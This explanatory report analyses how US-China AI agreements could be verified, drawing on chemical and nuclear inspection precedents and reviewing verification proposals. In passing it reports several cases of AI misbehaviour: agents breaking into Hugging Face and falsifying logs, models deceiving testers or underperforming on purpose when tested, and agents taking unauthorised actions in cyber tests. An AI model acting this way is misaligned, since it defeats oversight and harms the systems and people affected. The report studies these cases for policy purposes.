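States have tried several ways to let inspectors in while protecting secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state. The host can use "managed access" to shield anything unrelated to the suspicion. It can remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and limit sample analysis to whether certain chemicals are present. It can also ask inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all. If it restricts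 access, it has to make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

The treaty's routine inspections have worked well for declared sites. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so managed access has not been tested in the hardest cases. Britain did not request a challenge inspection even in 2018, when it accused Russia of poisoning a former spy with a Novichok nerve agent months after inspectors had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile. American law also allows the president to refuse a treaty inspection that might threaten national security.

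*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes something similar for large data centres. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. These checks could show that the equipment was intact but not who was using the chips, because an army's requests leave no equivalent of the chemical traces that inspectors look for in a sample.

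Chlorine is a closer parallel to a general-purpose model than nerve agents are. Industry needs large amounts of it, so the Chemical Weapons Convention bans its use as a weapon but not its production. Inspectors could not have kept Syria from having chlorine. After attacks there, investigators concluded from witness accounts, samples and munition fragments that the Syrian air force had dropped it on towns.

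### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Detailed measurements of a nuclear warhead's radiation could reveal its design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurements but shows inspectors only a simple result, such as a green or red light. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices to confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from weapons. Engineers demonstrated prototypes, but the governments never put them into use. Britain and Norway later built and tested their own.

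The main difficulty was trust in the device. An inspector may worry that it has a hidden switch that turns the light green for an empty container. The host may worry that it secretly stores the measurements. Each side would like to examine the device in private just before it is used, but then the other would no longer trust it. No arms treaty has used an information barrier to confirm that an object is a warhead. Under the New START treaty of 2010, inspectors could use simple neutron detectors to confirm that an object was non-nuclear when the host said it was.

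The trusted clusters described earlier, which would report only "pass" or "fail", apply the same principle to AI. This kind of check needs a question that both sides can define in advance. For a warhead, the question might be whether a container holds more than a certain mass of plutonium. Nobody has an equally precise test for whether a request to a chatbot is military.

Another AI model could read the requests behind the barrier and report only how many looked military. Hickey hopes that AI could make military activity easier to recognise by finding patterns in large amounts of information. But suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day and the checking model wrongly flags 0.1% of the civilian ones, or about 100,000. A thousand military analysts who each sent 50 requests would add at most 50,000 flags. If inspectors knew the error rate only to within half its value, they could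 not tell whether the analysts were using the service. The analysts could also reword their requests to look civilian.

### The national security exclusion

The IAEA's Additional Protocol gives inspectors more information and access than ordinary nuclear safeguards. The American version, in force since 2009, excludes activities "with direct national security significance" and any locations or information associated with them. The United States can also use managed access near such activities. Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons do not get the national security exclusion, because inspectors must be able to look for a secret weapons programme.

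The exclusion does little damage to the American protocol, because other states already know that the United States has nuclear weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows it to keep them. The United States accepted inspections mainly to encourage other countries to do the same. The same exclusion in an agreement against military use of AI would exempt the activity the agreement was meant to prevent.

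The good inspection from the earlier example shows how much difference an exemption makes. Suppose that any hidden programme has an 80% chance of being in an exempt cluster. At the civilian sites, inspectors would still catch 90% of the programmes located there, but they would raise an alarm about a programme elsewhere only by mistake. Their overall chance of an alarm when a programme exists falls to

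0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22%.

A clean result now lowers the original suspicion from 20% to only 17%, the same as the poor inspection did.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on how states behave rather than on what they may own or develop. The ban on using chlorine as a weapon is one such rule, as are pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Other states can enforce such a rule only if breaking it has effects they can see, and usually only after the damage is done. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid might have such effects, but using a commercial chatbot to sort intercepted messages would not.

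## What have the United States and China agreed, and can any of it be checked?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents, and to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. By the American account, they have also agreed to keep humans involved in other military decisions. They have not agreed to limit chips, training runs or models, and neither has accepted inspections of its data centres.

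| Date and place | What the two sides promised | What could show that they kept the promise |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | To exchange views on AI risks | The meeting itself |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Almost nothing visible from outside |
| May 2026, Beijing | New talks on AI, announced only by China | The talks taking place |
| September 2026, Washington | A regular dialogue, with the next exchange by November | The date and the list of participants |
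| September 2026, Washington | A channel for AI incidents | Warnings that match the victims' own records |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | By the American account, humans will be involved in military decisions that use AI | Almost nothing visible from outside |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping authorised the first talks when they met near San Francisco in 2023. Four people who attended those talks, in Geneva, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

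Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both governments sent the wrong people to the talks. The delegations were made up of diplomats and security officials, with no one from the institutions that understand frontier models or have authority over them. The two governments held no second round, and the channel lapsed after the change of president in Washington.

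In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describe this more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The White House summary published at the time supports the narrower version. That version would let a state use AI to detect incoming missiles, judge whether an attack is real and recommend a response, as long as a person makes the final decision.

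### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit. Asia Society noted afterwards that the US government had not issued a matching statement. It also warned that neither government had an institution with both the skill to test frontier models and the power to act on the results. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models but cannot stop a company from releasing one.

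The September summit produced an AI agreement that both sides confirmed. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a separate channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not limit the talks to systems smarter than people. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

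The announcement of the incident channel gave no starting date, did not define an incident and did not specify what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that officials had still not settled the details in mid-November.

### Can a rival check an incident warning?

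A rival can sometimes check a warning about an AI accident, because the accident may leave evidence in the rival's own country. Suppose Washington tells Beijing that an American company's AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, broke into a Chinese hospital's network on 3 March and read 200 files. If the hospital checks its server logs and finds that the agent copied 20,000 files, Beijing knows the warning was wrong or incomplete.

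Nuclear accidents offer a precedent. On 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion at Chernobyl, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power station. The Soviet Union, which had said nothing in public, admitted the accident that evening. Later that year, states adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. A state that breaks this rule by staying silent risks having the accident detected by radiation monitors abroad.

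AI incidents produce no signal like the radiation that lets other countries detect a nuclear accident. An agent that breaks into a foreign hospital may leave traces there, but a model that deceives its testers inside a company's laboratory leaves none abroad. Even the victim's records may be unreliable. When nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA.

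The government giving the warning may not know enough either. According to OpenAI's own technical report on the July attack, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. The problem is worse with open-weight models. If someone in a third country downloads a Chinese model and loses control of it, the Chinese developer has no logs of the incident, so Beijing may have nothing to report. American officials should therefore not treat every missing warning as a broken promise.

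Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at a consultancy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for warning each other. He thinks a likely trigger for a warning is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A threshold based on such harm would produce fewer warnings, but the rival could check a larger share of them because events like a hospital shutdown are easy to observe.

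His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A warning can help a government tell the two apart, but a state could pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. The victim might be able to confirm from its logs what the AI agent did, but not whether anyone had ordered it.

A government may also not answer a call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* cites critics of engagement who argue that Beijing has long been deceptive in military communications and will use AI talks mainly to complain about export controls. An unanswered call would be easier to notice than an omission by a government that did answer.

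### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads American relations with China, told CNBC that the two had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes him describing a narrower rule against launching a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

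The Chinese readout, or official summary, is more general. According to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Rediff (2026) quotes a similar passage from China's state news agency alongside Bessent's words. Neither passage mentions military decisions, and both record what Xi thought the countries should do, not what the leaders had agreed.

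| | Bessent's account | Chinese readout, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an agreement? | Yes | No, a proposal by Xi |
| What does it cover? | Military decisions | AI in general |
| What should humans do? | Be "involved" | Keep AI "under human control" |
| Are there exceptions? | Possibly, for actions that are not "major" | None mentioned |

The accounts don't contradict each other. Xi may have agreed to the military point in person and left it out of the readout, or Bessent may have reported a general remark as a specific commitment. A joint text would settle what they agreed, but the news reports do not mention one on military AI. The leaders did sign a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin the same day, repeating that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026)).

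Trump described the agreement more loosely, telling NBC that he and Xi had agreed that at least minimal guardrails for AI would be a good thing. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

Trump and Xi have another chance to make a written agreement at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump had said Xi would attend.

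### Why can't outsiders check human control?

A missile launched by an officer looks the same in flight as one launched by software. A state could also remove the officer from the process by changing a program, without building or moving anything a satellite could photograph.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, raised this question. It was meant to pass on launch orders if an American strike killed the leadership. The American researcher Bruce Blair described it publicly in 1993, after speaking to people who knew the Soviet command system. Insiders later said that its designers had considered full automation but left the last decision to a few officers in a bunker. The public outside the Soviet Union knew nothing of the system for eight years, and even afterwards had to rely on insiders to learn whether a human was in charge.

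Inspectors with full access would still have to agree on what counts as control. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds approving a target proposed by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds is "involved", as Bessent's wording requires, but may not be exercising much judgement. A log would record the approval but not how carefully the officer had considered the target.

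The nuclear pledge may hold even though nobody can check it. Leaders have their own strong reason not to let a program start a nuclear war, so each side can expect the other to keep the pledge most of the time. The argument is weaker for conventional weapons. A drone that waits for human approval is useless once the enemy jams its radio link, so an army at war has a reason to let it choose targets without approval. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI in weapons to face severe political obstacles.

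### What do the two governments want?

Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not let anyone stifle the technology, according to Veja. He also called AI almost entirely positive, but said some negative aspects needed great care. According to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, he said that both leaders want regulations. These statements are compatible if he would accept rules that Washington writes, or agrees with Beijing alone, but not rules from an international body. Before the September summit, he also wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*).

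Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). In July he had opened an AI conference in Shanghai with a speech calling for a "just and equitable system" of global AI governance. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists the speech among signs that Beijing takes the subject seriously, but MIRI wants a treaty, so it was looking for encouraging statements.

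Each position suits the country that holds it. International rules might slow the United States more than China, because the United States leads. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He thinks the relationship may not allow much more than the September results.

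### Turning promises into claims

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum, a group that organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, published a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers on how the two countries might check such promises. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) first turns broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, then discusses three complementary approaches to checking them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

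Suppose the shared goal is to keep AI from helping amateurs make biological weapons. A state could claim that every model it trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP answered fewer than 5% of an agreed set of dangerous questions before its release. That would be better than claiming "our models are safe", which is too vague to check.

Under oversight, a national regulator or outside auditor could check the claim by watching the test and reporting the result to the other country. This could start soonest, but the other country has to trust the auditor. *Local detours on a narrow path* acknowledges that Chinese regulators can lack the independence or power to enforce even national law, let alone a treaty, but replies that the IAEA already inspects civil nuclear sites in China alongside Chinese agencies. That is a useful precedent for competent inspection but a limited one for openness, because China,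 as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which sites to offer for inspection.

Proof replaces some of that trust with mathematics. According to Lawfare, cryptographers have developed ways for one party to run an agreed program on secret data and convince another party that the result is correct. A developer could prove its model's score without showing anyone the weights. But these proofs are slow to produce. In 2024 three researchers presented zkLLM, which could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving the answers to 1,000 questions would take about 250 hours, and frontier models are far larger.

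A proof also covers only the model that the developer submits. The developer could release a different one without being detected unless somebody compared the two. A model might also detect that it is being tested and perform below its actual ability, and the proof would then confirm a misleading score.

The third approach is to monitor the chips and data centres themselves. This could help check that no unreported model had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which neither an auditor at the test nor a cryptographic proof can establish. Most of the equipment needed has only been designed or tested in small trials.

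Shih and colleagues acknowledge that some methods are more mature than others and that acceptable arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with the authorities. They also recommend that the two countries develop the tools in ways both can trust. Bucknall and colleagues had reached a similar view in 2025, when they compared areas of AI safety research in which rivals might cooperate. They worried that joint work could make AI more capable, help the rival catch up, leak secrets or let a partner plant a backdoor, but they found verification research among the better candidates.

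One precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. Two years later, both countries ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests. A similar experiment for AI could use a small data centre built for the purpose, so neither side would have to open a real one to the other.

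### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, as part of his call for a slowdown, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that an embedded evaluator would have the same access as an employee while a model was in training. The evaluator would test whether the model had crossed agreed danger thresholds, and crossing one would trigger further checks. Anthropic promised to accept such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

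This would let outsiders test unreleased models, and outside testers do find problems. Dong (2026) notes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled cyber tests. Dong teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the demand for proof does not come only from the West.

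Chinese law has no equivalent role. According to Zhao, Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but their powers mostly apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. A Chinese standards committee has published a framework that covers models deceiving their evaluators and escaping from test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. The framework is only guidance and does not give outsiders continuing access to a laboratory.

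An American evaluator in an American company would also do little to reassure Beijing, because Chinese officials would have to believe that the evaluator was honest and had Washington's permission to report bad news. Beijing would find a Chinese evaluator more convincing, but an evaluator with an employee's access could learn the training methods the company most wants to protect. A compromise might be an evaluator from a third country who could report only whether a model had crossed a threshold.

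Amodei combined his proposal with measures to block chip sales to China, restrict distillation and prevent the theft of weights. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the competitive effects as well as the safety benefits. There is also a gap on the American side, because an evaluator at Anthropic could test a model before delivery but would see no more than Anthropic does of how the Pentagon uses it on a classified network.

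### MIRI's draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The most demanding proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four MIRI researchers drafted in 2025. They think superintelligence built with current methods could cause human extinction, and that even a 10% chance of this would be unacceptable. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI.

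The draft has three levels of control over training:

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** nobody may train a model.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP:** developers need approval, and the coalition monitors the run.
- **Below 10²² FLOP:** developers are free to train.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so it would have been illegal under the draft. The coalition would also ban any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. On the assumptions used earlier, they would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored owner who kept to this limit therefore couldn't train a banned model in any reasonable time.

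At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, because remote monitoring is not ready. The coalition would search for existing chips using company reports, electricity records, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. It would also track new chips from the factory. The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and each could keep gathering intelligence on the other.

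Finding the chips would be the hardest part. Sixteen H100s fit in an ordinary office, where satellites would not detect them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a million chips could remain untraced even after further work, which would be enough for 62,500 groups of 16. The coalition would not have to find every chip, because a secret project would need to bring many together or connect them. But if the coalition found 99% of the million, 10,000 would remain, and 10,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in three days.

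The limit would also weaken as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could match R1 with 10²⁴ FLOP about 16 months after its release. The draft therefore also bans some research into better algorithms. This ban is harder to verify than a chip count, because researchers can work out a new training method on a whiteboard and test it on a small computer. The draft relies on national laws and several kinds of checking to stop such research, but a government that wanted it to continue could choose not to enforce its law.

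MIRI's draft agreement would not end military use of AI either. Sixteen H100s can run DeepSeek's V3, so an army could keep an unmonitored copy in every headquarters. This is a limit of the draft rather than a flaw, because MIRI aims to stop the development of more capable models.

The four researchers concede that their plan would mean giving up useful AI, end the United States' lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will does not exist, and suggest introducing the agreement in stages. Their case depends mainly on how likely extinction is. Someone who accepts their estimate of 10% may think the plan worthwhile despite these drawbacks, but anyone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 will probably see inspectors in every large data centre as the greater danger.
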